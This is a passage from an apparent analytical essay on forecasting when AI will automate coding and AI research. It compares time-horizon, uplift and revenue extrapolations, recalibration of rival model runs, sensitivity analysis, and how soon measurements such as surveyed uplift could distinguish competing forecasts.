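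They conceded that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped and poorly presented, but said they should have given the curve more weight. METR defines the length of a task by how long humans take, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would probably have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long projects draw largely on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend on many separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that gets better at those skills should therefore improve at many long tasks at once.

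The argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin somewhere between week-long and months-long tasks. A 16-hour horizon that doubles every 4 months takes more than a year to reach a working month. Both sides could therefore expect a steady trend up to now, so it is weak evidence against the forecasters' view.

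It isn't evidence for that view either. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton doubted that METR's measurements justify giving a superexponential fit even 5 percent weight. The AI Futures Project largely agreed and replied that its reasons were conceptual. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, compares a straight line, an accelerating curve, a flexible power law and a curve that levels off. It concludes that the data give little help in choosing among them, so the choice depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

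Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so much of the growth between them was in the range where difficulty hardly changes. A doubling time fitted to those years may be too short for longer tasks.

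### How long a horizon is enough

No one knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. For the similar milestone in the *AI 2027* model, Lifland chose 10 years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, both at 80 percent success. That 80-fold difference is more than six doublings, which would take about two years at 4 months per doubling. Lifland and colleagues now think it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

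One reason is that long projects may not be a harder kind of task. Cotra points out that debugging a single failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas a month of software work usually splits into parts. If all long projects were bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing the others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting a six-month project cleanly into such tasks might itself take two months.

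Accounting for real work could also raise the threshold. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A forecaster who thinks an Automated Coder must handle real month-long projects in a company might therefore need to set the threshold at a benchmark horizon of about three years. At a constant 4 months per doubling, that adds 20 months to the forecast.

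The threshold matters more when the curve is also in doubt. These waits start from 16 hours and a first doubling of 4 months:

| Horizon needed | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 12 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| 100 working years | 31 months | 54 months | 106 months |

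The "doubling difficulty growth factor" in the AI Futures Model is similar to r, but it applies to effective compute instead of time. If one doubling of the horizon takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the next takes that number multiplied by the factor. METR reported that changing this factor can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the factor precisely, and that even rough estimates of uplift would give much tighter intervals.

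### Extending uplift

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues still considered the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. By August the same forecasters gave the most weight to coding uplift. Their simple model, the one that forecasters A and B used, is

uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(t/T)

The model subtracts 1 from the uplift because 1x means AI makes no difference. With Kokotajlo's medians, which forecaster A shares, going from 2x to 20x takes 5 × log2(19/1), or about 21 months.

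The threshold is uncertain here too, but the uncertainty matters less. The median run of the full AI Futures Model reaches the Automated Coder at 32x. Lifland and colleagues expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, because the model ignores that companies can use AI even for coding tasks that humans do more efficiently. Using 32x instead of 20x delays the forecast date by less than four months.

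One reader of the August post questioned whether any speed-up could serve as a threshold, because if AI can only help human programmers, a company that fires them gets nothing done, however much AI had sped them up. The full model avoids this problem by defining the milestone as the point where AI can do every coding task, and calculating the uplift from that. In the simple version, 20x is only a proxy for AI's ability to work without human programmers. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also worries that AI's judgement and alignment may improve more slowly than its technical skill, in which case the uplift trend could slow before AI can work alone.

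The doubling time has a larger effect on the date, and the evidence for it comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. These gave an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about two months. However, Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in Anthropic's capabilities index. When the forecasters instead used the date at which the trend would have reached its score, they got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

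Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the error cancels out of the doubling time. But a small error in the earlier survey would change the doubling time a lot, because that survey's result is close to 1. If uplift in September 2025 was really 1.5x rather than 1.25x, the adjusted doubling time is nearly 5 months instead of 3.5. The surveys are also not quite comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey.

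### Extending revenue

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but its connection to coding is looser. In the August model, revenue grows exponentially with the capabilities index:

revenue = present revenue × g^((ECI − 161)/15)

Here g is the factor by which revenue grows for every 15-point rise in the index. The index was 161 and rising by 15 points a year, so g is also the current annual growth factor of 5 to 7. They tied revenue to the index instead of the date so that the forecast would respond if data-centre construction slowed or AI sped up research.

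The threshold is a guess at how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. The milestone's definition does not imply a particular revenue. A company could use such an AI internally for months before selling it, or earn the same amount from a weaker AI with many more customers. Raising the threshold tenfold delays the forecast by 14 to 17 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose all the inputs. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

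Kokotajlo also checked the dates against the *AI 2027* scenario, in which automated coding arrives at the start of 2027. The group estimated that real progress had been roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo used 75 percent, which moves automated coding to mid-2027, while 60 percent moves it to early 2028. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues expected even the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, in 2027, so the agreement among the August methods had been a poor guide to how much the forecasts might change.

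### From uplift growth to automation velocity

Kwa's model provides a reason for uplift minus 1 to grow exponentially. In his second equation, f is a logistic function of v(log CS − log E), where CS is effective compute and E is the compute requirement for automating half of AI research. For any logistic function, f/(1 − f) is the exponential of whatever goes into it, so

f/(1 − f) = (CS/E)^v

Kwa's rule for the speed-up in research labour is 1/(1 − f). Subtracting 1 from this leaves f/(1 − f), and therefore

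uplift − 1 = (CS/E)^v

When effective compute equals E, uplift is 2x. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, uplift minus 1 grows by a factor of G^v, and its doubling time in months is

T = 12 × ln 2 / (v × ln G)

At 13-fold growth, the doubling time is 3.24 months times 1/v. Kwa's range for 1/v, 1.5 to 4.2, implies doubling times of about 4.9 to 13.6 months. According to METR, Kwa's colleague David Rein would start the range at 2.1, which would raise the shortest doubling time to 6.8 months.

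Kokotajlo's 5 months corresponds to a 1/v of 1.54, close to the fastest value that Kwa allows. The 3.5 months from the adjusted surveys corresponds to 1.08, and forecaster B's 19 months to 5.9, both outside Kwa's range. Someone who accepts the surveys therefore implicitly disagrees about the automation velocity with someone who accepts Kwa's guesses.

The disagreement greatly affects how much compute automation needs. For uplift to go from 2x to 20x, effective compute must grow by a factor of 19^(1/v), which is 83 at the fast end of Kwa's range and about 235,000 at the slow end. If effective compute grows a steady 13-fold a year, this takes 21 months at the fast end and nearly five years at the slow end.

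The exponential trend holds only while effective compute grows at a steady rate and f follows Kwa's curve. The AI Futures Model's curve levels off at 105 percent, so its uplift grows faster than exponentially as full automation approaches. Where the logistic function equals 0.9, Kwa's rule gives an uplift of 10x. The AI Futures Model multiplies that 0.9 by 1.05, so f is 0.945 and the same rule gives 18x. At much lower levels of automation the two curves are similar, so measuring uplift now would do little to distinguish them.

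Kwa's f also covers all of AI research, while the surveys and the August model concern coding. Suppose coding would take half of researchers' time without AI, and AI doesn't help with the rest. Kwa's equations don't let one task substitute for another, so a coding uplift of 2x cuts the time for the whole job to 75 percent of the original, which is a researcher uplift of 1.33x. A coding uplift of 3x cuts it to 67 percent, or 1.5x. If coding uplift rises from 2x to 3x over 5 months, coding uplift minus 1 doubles in those 5 months, but researcher uplift minus 1 is doubling only about every 8.5 months, which makes 1/v about 2.6. Putting the 5-month coding figure straight into Kwa's equations would overestimate the automation velocity by about 70 percent.

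## Setting up rival runs and finding which assumptions matter

Two forecasters who disagree about the automation velocity can each run the same model with their own value and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if both runs match existing data. Changing one parameter usually breaks that match, so the modeller has to adjust others to restore it.

### Recalibrating each run

Suppose that researcher uplift in Kwa's model is 1.5x today, and that one forecaster sets 1/v to 2 while another sets it to 4. With 1/v at 2, an uplift of 1.5x implies that E, the effective compute needed to automate half of AI research, is 4 times today's level. If the modeller changes 1/v to 4 and leaves E alone, today's uplift rises to 1.71x. Raising E to 16 times today's effective compute brings the uplift back to 1.5x.

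| Uplift | Fast automation (1/v = 2) | Slow automation (1/v = 4), recalibrated | Slow automation, E left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.71x |
| After 6.5 months | 2.0x | 1.71x | 2.0x |
| After 12 months | 2.8x | 1.95x | 2.34x |

Without recalibration, the slow run starts ahead and the fast run catches up after six and a half months. A study that found 1.7x today would then wrongly seem to favour slow automation, and one carried out when the runs cross would wrongly seem useless. With recalibration, the gap between the runs starts at zero and reaches 44 percent after a year.

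Kwa mostly avoids this problem because METR's published simulations start from January 2026 values for f and for the growth of software efficiency, which together determine E. But f ranges from 0.25 to 0.5, so two random draws may start with uplifts of 1.33x and 2x. Two runs meant to test the automation velocity need to start from the same f.

Lifland and colleagues list three quantities that determine how coding labour grows with capability in the AI Futures Model: today's coding uplift, the spread in difficulty among coding tasks, and the capability level of the Automated Coder. Someone who puts the Automated Coder further away without changing today's uplift therefore has to make automation slower on the way there. Kwa's formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose uplift is 2x today, and one forecaster thinks it will reach 20x when effective compute has grown by a factor of 1,000, while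 another thinks this will take a factor of 100,000. The first forecaster's belief implies a 1/v of about 2.3 and an uplift of 4.0x a year from now, and the second's implies a 1/v of about 3.9 and an uplift of 2.9x. A modeller who moved the threshold without refitting the curve would miss this real difference in early uplift.

Recalibration can also mistakenly count AI's help twice. The AI Futures Model used to assume that current progress was as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone. Suppose the time horizon doubled three times in a year while effective compute grew 13-fold, but would have grown only 10-fold without AI's help. Under the old assumption, the model would attribute the three doublings to 10-fold growth. A run with 13-fold growth would then produce 3.3 doublings a year instead of the observed three, and forecast the Automated Coder too early. Lifland and colleagues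 removed the assumption in August 2026 because AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

Sometimes changing one parameter's value changes what another parameter means. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating time-horizon curve with a constant doubling time, which moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. He doubted that he should have kept his other parameters fixed. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches. Someone who insists on a constant doubling time must therefore mean something else by "time horizon", and would probably choose a different threshold for the Automated Coder.

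### Rivals on dates and rivals on takeoff

Some rival settings give different dates for AI taking over coding, while others give the same date but different rates of AI improvement afterwards. These differences are easy to confuse because a parameter that delays the Automated Coder can also slow the takeoff that follows.

One parameter in the AI Futures Model sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. Kwa found on the model's website that raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to over 4. One of the modellers then tested whether the parameter affected takeoff directly. With a value of 0.99, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. The modeller restored the original value and raised the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead, which moved these dates to December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff took four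 years and two months in both runs. The parameter had slowed takeoff mainly by delaying its start to a time when computing power was growing more slowly.

That was a good test of the model, but the two runs wouldn't be a fair pair to test against real-world evidence. One starts with a doubling time of 9.5 months, which already conflicts with the little over 4 months in METR's data since 2023.

The modeller can build rival takeoff runs by varying m, which sets how fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last when m is at its median of 0.248, and about 14 percent less time when m is 0.40. If the first doubling takes six months in both runs, five doublings take 45 months with the lower value and 23 months with the higher one.

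The AI Futures Model specifies how good the Automated Coder's taste will be and works out earlier values from m. If the Automated Coder is two years away and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the run with the faster takeoff starts with taste 2.2 times worse than the slower run. Poor taste in today's AI would then misleadingly look like evidence for a fast takeoff. If the modeller instead gives both runs the same taste today, taste improves 1.9x over the next year in the slow run and 2.8x in the fast one, so good results on a taste test count in favour of a fast takeoff. The better taste also brings the Automated Coder forward somewhat, so the modeller has to raise the Automated Coder's compute requirement until the dates match again.

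### Finding out which parameters matter

A model with 33 parameters has far too many possible pairs of runs to compare, so modellers first look for the parameters that affect the result most. They usually use one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, in which they change one parameter, keep the rest at their defaults, and record how much the result changes. This method is quick, but it can mislead when the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

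The time for uplift to go from 2x to 20x in Kwa's model shows this with two parameters. If effective compute grows by a constant factor of G each year, the wait in years is (1/v) × ln 19 / ln G:

| | G = 13 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 1.5 | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 1/v = 4 | 4.6 years | 8.5 years |

Starting from the top left, slower automation alone adds 2.9 years and slower growth alone adds 1.5. Adding these two effects would give a wait of about 6.1 years, but making both changes together gives 8.5, because slow automation requires more effective compute and slow growth makes each increase in compute take longer.

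Global methods vary all the parameters across their ranges. Monte Carlo sampling, the simplest, draws a random value for every parameter, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. It gives a distribution of dates, and the modeller can check which parameters correlate with the date.

Morris screening starts from a random combination of values, changes each parameter in turn, and records the effects, then repeats this from other starting points. The average size of a parameter's effect measures its importance. Variation in the effect means that the parameter interacts with others or that its effect is nonlinear. In the table, raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4 adds 2.9 years in one column and 5.3 in the other. The average effect is therefore 4.1 years, and the difference between the columns shows that 1/v interacts with growth.

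Sobol indices divide the variance of the result among the parameters and their interactions. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from that parameter alone, after averaging over the others. If the four cells of the table are equally likely, 1/v accounts for 66 percent of the variance, growth for 28 percent, and their interaction for 6 percent. A parameter's total index adds every interaction that involves it, which gives 72 percent for 1/v and 34 percent for growth.

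Morris screening needs far fewer model runs than estimating Sobol indices. When the AI Futures Model launched, one run took around a second. At that speed, Morris screening of 33 parameters from 20 starting points takes 680 runs, or about 11 minutes. A common way of estimating Sobol indices for the same parameters, with a base sample of 1,000, takes about 35,000 runs, or nearly ten hours. A modeller can therefore use Morris screening to discard the unimportant parameters and calculate Sobol indices for the rest.

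These results depend on the ranges the modeller chose. A parameter with an unrealistically narrow range will look unimportant, and one that the modeller never varies won't appear at all. Correlations between parameters can also make one look more important than it is. Because the AI Futures Project linked improvement in coding to improvement in taste, a taste parameter may be correlated with the date of the Automated Coder while having little effect on it. Numerical errors can also look like sensitivity. Epoch AI warns that optimisation errors make GATE unreliable for certain parameter ranges.

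### Parameters that offset each other

An important parameter may be impossible to estimate from past data. A parameter is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. When two parameters can offset each other, the data determine only some combination of them, and more of the same data won't separate them.

In Kwa's model, software efficiency grows at a constant rate if research output rises just fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty of improvements. Suppose human labour doubles every year, computing power grows 2.6x, f is constant, and software efficiency grows 5x. These two settings reproduce that history exactly:

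| | α (labour) | ζ (computing power) | β (difficulty) | Yearly growth in research output | Yearly growth in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Setting 2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 2.1x | 2.1x |

All the values are within Kwa's ranges. A century of such data would not distinguish the settings, because multiplying α, ζ and β by the same number leaves steady growth unchanged. Distinguishing them requires inputs that depart from their trend. For example, if AI suddenly made research labour ten times as productive, research would speed up by 1.58x under Setting 1 and 1.45x under Setting 2.

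Measuring improvements in AI's research taste would also hardly distinguish Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model from Halstead's. The model calculates how fast AI's taste improves from two parameters: how quickly AI moves up through the range of human researchers, and how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one. The rate depends only on the first multiplied by the logarithm of the second. In August 2026 Kokotajlo used 3 and 4, while Halstead used 2.69 and 4.35, so the products differ by only 5 percent. Comparing top and median human researchers would help, because it would determine the second parameter without relying on AI's progress.

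Modellers can therefore either find separate evidence about one parameter or estimate the combination itself. They shouldn't expect ordinary trend data to distinguish between two settings from the same combination.

### The published analyses

In a sensitivity analysis for METR, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, sampled the others from their ranges, and found the median year in which automation reached 99 percent. High values of β and 1/v delayed that year the most, while the other parameters had modest effects.

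The automation velocity, v, matters because the effective compute needed depends on the exponent 1/v. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is about 1,000 times as much at the fast end of Kwa's range and 240 million times as much at the slow end. β matters because it applies to software efficiency, which grows faster than either computing power or human labour. Suppose research output rises 2.5x over a year and software efficiency starts out growing 5x a year. By the end of the year, software efficiency would be growing 9.5x a year if β is 0.3, but only 3.3x a year if β is 0.9.

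Although AI contributes through labour, labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ), matters less while labour and computing power are both growing quickly. Raising it only shifts weight from computing power to labour. For example, if human labour doubles in a year, f rises from 50 to 73 percent, and computing power grows 2.6x, then with α + ζ at 0.9, research output rises 2.5x at a labour share of 0.12 and 2.6x at 0.35. The same change in labour's share would matter much more if computing power stopped growing. Kwa's analysis couldn't show this because every simulation used the same schedule for computing power.

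The effects of slow automation and β also interact. Slow automation alone pushes the median date to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 alone gives 2034. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 require both. He went further and wrote that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or someone deliberately slowed it. The sensitivity analysis supports this claim only to the extent that his parameter ranges and growth schedules are right.

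Which parameters matter most in the AI Futures Model depends on the question. Kwa's December 2025 notes on its sensitivity analysis list three that strongly affect the date of the Automated Coder: how much the time-horizon curve accelerates, the present doubling time, and the horizon the Automated Coder needs. Takeoff is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves. Several other parameters could stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years, including the Automated Coder's taste, the speed of research with unlimited coding labour, and the slowdown from having a tenth of the computing power for experiments. The lists don't overlap, so knowing which parameters drive the date is little help in choosing which ones to vary in a dispute about takeoff.

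Changing a model's equations can matter more than changing any of its parameters. With median settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model predicted one in December 2031. The forecasters attributed about two of the five extra years to early research automation having a smaller effect in the newer model, partly because the older model did not account for diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and including computing power for experiments added about another. Only about one year came from revised parameter estimates, so a sensitivity analysis of the older model's parameters would have missed most of the difference.

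Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis of Davidson's model with 10,000 samples. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work. Davidson's best-guess settings gave 2040, so setting every parameter to its central value does not necessarily give the median forecast. Among simulations that reached full automation before 2100, the median takeoff lasted 3.6 years. Excluding the other simulations probably makes takeoff look faster, because those in which progress stalls are the most likely not to reach full automation by then.

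Epoch AI also published a parameter-importance analysis, which it called "superficial". An expert reviewer of Davidson's report criticised the approach in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The approach varied each parameter while holding the others at their defaults. The reviewer asked for effects averaged over the other parameters' values, interactions between pairs, and correlations across the Monte Carlo simulations. The reviewer thought the most important input was probably the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation. The reviewer also found the results highly sensitive to whether companies could substitute compute used to run AI for compute used to train it, an option that was switched off in the version under review.

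### When a smaller gap means a later date

Davidson's best guess is that 20 percent automation requires 10^32 operations and full automation requires 10^36, a gap of 10,000x. Reducing this gap to 100x delays full automation in the model, even though it sounds like an assumption that favours early automation.

This happens because the model keeps the requirement for full automation at 10^36, so a smaller gap raises the requirement for 20 percent automation to 10^34. AI then starts helping with research later and investors increase their spending later, so the world takes longer to reach 10^36, but takeoff, the period between 20 and 100 percent automation, gets shorter. If the modeller keeps the 20 percent requirement at 10^32, a smaller gap lowers the requirement for full automation, which then comes sooner. To define a rival run with a smaller gap, the modeller therefore needs to specify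 which requirement stays fixed.

The reviewer thought the result was counterintuitive enough that the report should point it out wherever it came up, especially in comparisons between "more aggressive" and "less aggressive" scenarios, but did not call it wrong. The result follows from the feedback loop, and it is reasonable if early automation speeds up research and attracts money.

Another critic found a result that is harder to defend. Suppose the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson assumed, but the requirement for 20 percent automation stays at 10^32. In the model, investors then wake up to AI, at 6 percent automation, about two and a half years earlier. This happens because the code draws the whole curve from the requirement for full automation and the gap between that and the 20 percent requirement. Widening the gap stretches the curve in both directions, so the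 requirement for 5 percent automation falls by a factor of about 12, even though there is no new evidence about easy tasks.

The critic rewrote the code so that requirements below 20 percent no longer depended on the gap. If some new technique took AI straight from 20 percent to full automation, it would bring full automation forward by a little over a year under Davidson's original curve and by 3.4 years under the rewritten one. The original curve is defensible, since tasks close together in difficulty above 20 percent may well be close together below it. But a forecaster should be able to reject that empirical assumption without changing anything else.

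The critic also disputed Davidson's broader conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means an earlier date. The conclusion holds when only the gap changes, but whatever makes takeoff slow might also make it harder for AI's work on some tasks to compensate for scarce human work on others. When the critic widened the gap to 10^7, lowered the substitution parameter ρ from −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the trade-off between training AI and running it, takeoff was slower and full automation came later. Since it is unclear which parameters move together, Davidson's conclusion is better treated as a property of the model than as a forecast.

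### Large effects that appear late

The reviewer suggested looking for the earliest surprising predictions that someone could test, perhaps around 2027. The parameters that most affect the final outcome may not produce any such predictions. One example is the AI Futures Model's ceiling on research speed for a fixed amount of computing power, which the forecasters put anywhere from 2x to 201x. This table uses their formula for experiment throughput. Both runs set a to 0.6, so a little extra labour has the same effect today in each. Setting r to −0.222 gives a ceiling of 10x, and setting it to −0.111 gives 100x.

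| Coding labour | Research speed, ceiling of 10x | Research speed, ceiling of 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.15x | 1.15x |
| 20x | 1.72x | 1.77x |
| 10,000x | 3.8x | 4.8x |
| Unlimited | 10x | 100x |

At 20x, about where the simple uplift model puts the Automated Coder, the runs differ by only 3 percent. No existing measurement of research speed is accurate enough to detect that difference, so someone could be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten and see no sign of it until AI had taken over coding.

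Conversely, in Kwa's model, today's automation fraction has only a modest effect on the date of 99 percent automation, but its range implies present uplifts from 1.33x to 2x. A good study could narrow that range now and still leave most of the disagreement about the date. Modellers therefore need to repeat the sensitivity analysis using quantities that people could measure over the next year or two as outputs, instead of the milestone date.

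## Finding which quantity separates the rival runs first

Two recalibrated runs match in the present and then diverge. How soon a measurement could distinguish them depends on how fast the gap grows and how accurate the measurement is. A modeller can work this out for every quantity the model predicts before anyone pays for a study.

### The separation calculation

The modeller does the following for each observable:

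1. Read the predicted value from both runs at regular dates, such as every three months.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two values. Call this gap Δ.
3. Divide Δ by s, the standard error of the measurement in log units.
4. Find the first date on which Δ/s reaches a chosen threshold, such as 2. This is the separation date.

Logarithms suit these quantities because the errors are mostly proportional. A survey that overstates a 2x uplift by half will probably overstate a 10x uplift by about half too. If the typical error is a factor of k, s is ln k, and about two thirds of measurements should fall within a factor of k of the truth.

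Researchers usually publish a 95 percent interval instead of a standard error. The interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so s is ln(upper/lower)/3.92. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That makes s about 0.16, an error factor of 1.17.

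The two forecasters in the opening example expected coding uplifts of 6.3x and 2.5x in August 2027, so Δ is ln(6.3/2.5), or 0.92. With an error factor of 2, s is 0.69 and Δ/s is only 1.3. With an error factor of 1.25, Δ/s is 4.1.

### What one measurement is worth

The threshold of 2 is a convention. To see what it means, suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution in log units, that the two runs predict a and b for the logarithm of the observable, and that the measurement gives y. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the measurement should change the odds between the runs. Its logarithm is

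ln(likelihood ratio) = [(y − b)² − (y − a)²] / (2s²)

If the run that predicts a is right, y equals a plus a random error. The squared errors cancel, the remaining error term averages zero, and the expected value is

Δ²/(2s²)

The ratio varies from one measurement to another, with a standard deviation of Δ/s in its logarithm. Some measurements therefore favour the wrong run:

| Δ/s | Expected log-likelihood ratio | Equivalent odds | Chance of favouring the wrong run |
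|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.1 to 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 to 1 | 7% |

At the threshold of 2, someone who began with even odds would typically end up about 88 percent confident in the right run. That is useful evidence, but it would not settle an argument between people who began with very different odds.

Because the formula squares Δ/s, halving the error helps as much as taking four independent measurements. But repeated measurements are rarely independent. Four surveys that ask the same staff the same misleading question would share most of their error, so averaging them would hardly help.

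### A worked example in Kwa's model

This example concerns the automation velocity, one of the two parameters that matter most for Kwa's forecast. Kwa hasn't published the comparison, so the figures below come from a new numerical solution of the two equations in his note for METR.

Both runs start with an automation fraction of 0.4, which means a researcher uplift of 1.67x. Software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and human research labour doubles every year. Both runs use α = 0.225, ζ = 0.675 and β = 0.65, all within Kwa's ranges. They differ only in 1/v, which is 1.5 in run A and 4.2 in run B, the two ends of his range.

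If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, AI would automate 99 percent of AI research after about 2.9 years in run A and 8.2 years in run B. Solving the equations in full barely changes run A's time but lengthens run B's to nearly nine years, because software progress slows when AI contributes less. Kwa's published simulations would make run B's time longer still, because they assume that computing power and human labour grow more slowly from the end of this decade.

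The two observables are researcher uplift and the growth rate of effective compute. An index such as the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so the table gives the growth rate in index points a year, with today's 13-fold growth set to 15 points. The error factors are 1.5 for uplift, which is an assumption, and 1.17 for the growth rate, which comes from METR's interval.

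| Months from now | Uplift, run A | Uplift, run B | Δ/s for uplift | Index points a year, run A | Index points a year, run B | Δ/s for growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67x | 1.67x | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.6x | 1.9x | 0.7 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 4.6x | 2.2x | 1.8 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 9.6x | 2.6x | 3.2 | 15.3 | 13.8 | 0.7 |

Uplift separates the runs first. The difference in uplift reaches the threshold of 2 standard errors just before month 13, about 22 months before run A reaches 99 percent automation. When run A reaches that level, the difference in growth rate is still below the threshold, at about 18 percent, or 1.1 standard errors. At month 12, a single uplift measurement distinguishes the runs as well as about 17 independent measurements of the growth rate.

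The growth rate differs little between the runs because each step from uplift to overall progress shrinks the gap. At month 12, uplift is 2.1 times as high in run A as in run B. Research output scales with uplift to the power of α, which is 0.225, so it is only 1.18 times as high. Run A has also used up more of the easy improvements, so its software efficiency grows only 1.12 times as fast. Training compute grows at the same pace in both runs, which reduces the difference in overall progress to 7 percent.

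Even that overstates how well the growth rate separates the runs, because the table gives the rate at each moment, while METR's estimate covers about a year of progress. Over the first 12 months, the index would gain 14.9 points in run A and 14.4 in run B, a gap of 3 percent, or 0.2 standard errors. A shorter measurement period would show the latest growth more clearly but would include fewer new models, so the error would be larger.

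The level of the index won't work either, because in the same figures the runs differ by only half a point after a year, which would be very hard to detect. Training compute can't separate the runs because it is identical in both. The automation fraction differs a lot, at 78 percent against 55 percent after a year, but researchers would have to infer it from uplift.

### Giving the rival a chance to refit

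Statisticians have a well-developed theory for this problem. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) describes a criterion that Atkinson and Fedorov proposed in 1975. The experimenter fixes one model and its parameter values, then chooses the measurements that leave the largest gap between the two models after the rival's parameters are refitted to make that gap as small as possible. *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (2016) explains that, when the models are close together, this gap is proportional to a number that governs the power of a likelihood-ratio test between them. For a single measurement with normal errors and no refitting, that number is (Δ/s)², twice the expected log-likelihood ratio.

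The theory also covers errors that are not normal, for which experimenters use KL-optimality, as *T-optimal designs for multi-factor polynomial regression models via a semidefinite relaxation method* (2018) notes. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected log-likelihood ratio. Allowing for non-normal errors could matter for uplift surveys, in which a few respondents may report enormous gains.

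In the worked example, refitting moves the separation date from month 13 to month 15. Both runs start at 1.67x by construction, but a study of today's uplift would have an error too. If run A is right and next year's measurement is high, a defender of run B could claim that automation was already at 50 percent today, the top of Kwa's range. Today's uplift would then be 2x, only 0.4 standard errors above a measurement of 1.67x, and run B's prediction for month 12 would rise from 2.2x to 2.8x. This would reduce the mismatch at month 12 from 1.8 standard errors to 1.2. The combined mismatch across the two measurements, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares, would be 1.3 standard errors.

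A modeller who compares only the two original runs will therefore expect to tell them apart too early. The modeller can avoid this by calculating the gap after refitting or by measuring the starting point well. A more accurate study today would leave less room for adjustment, although today's uplift alone can't show which run is right.

The separation date is similar to what climate scientists call the time of emergence, which is when the change in a region's climate becomes large compared with its natural variability. They usually compare a changing climate with an unchanging one, whereas both runs here predict change and differ in how much. The separation date also depends partly on how much people are willing to spend, because a better study can reduce the error in measured uplift, while better thermometers do not make the weather less variable.

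### Testing the ranking

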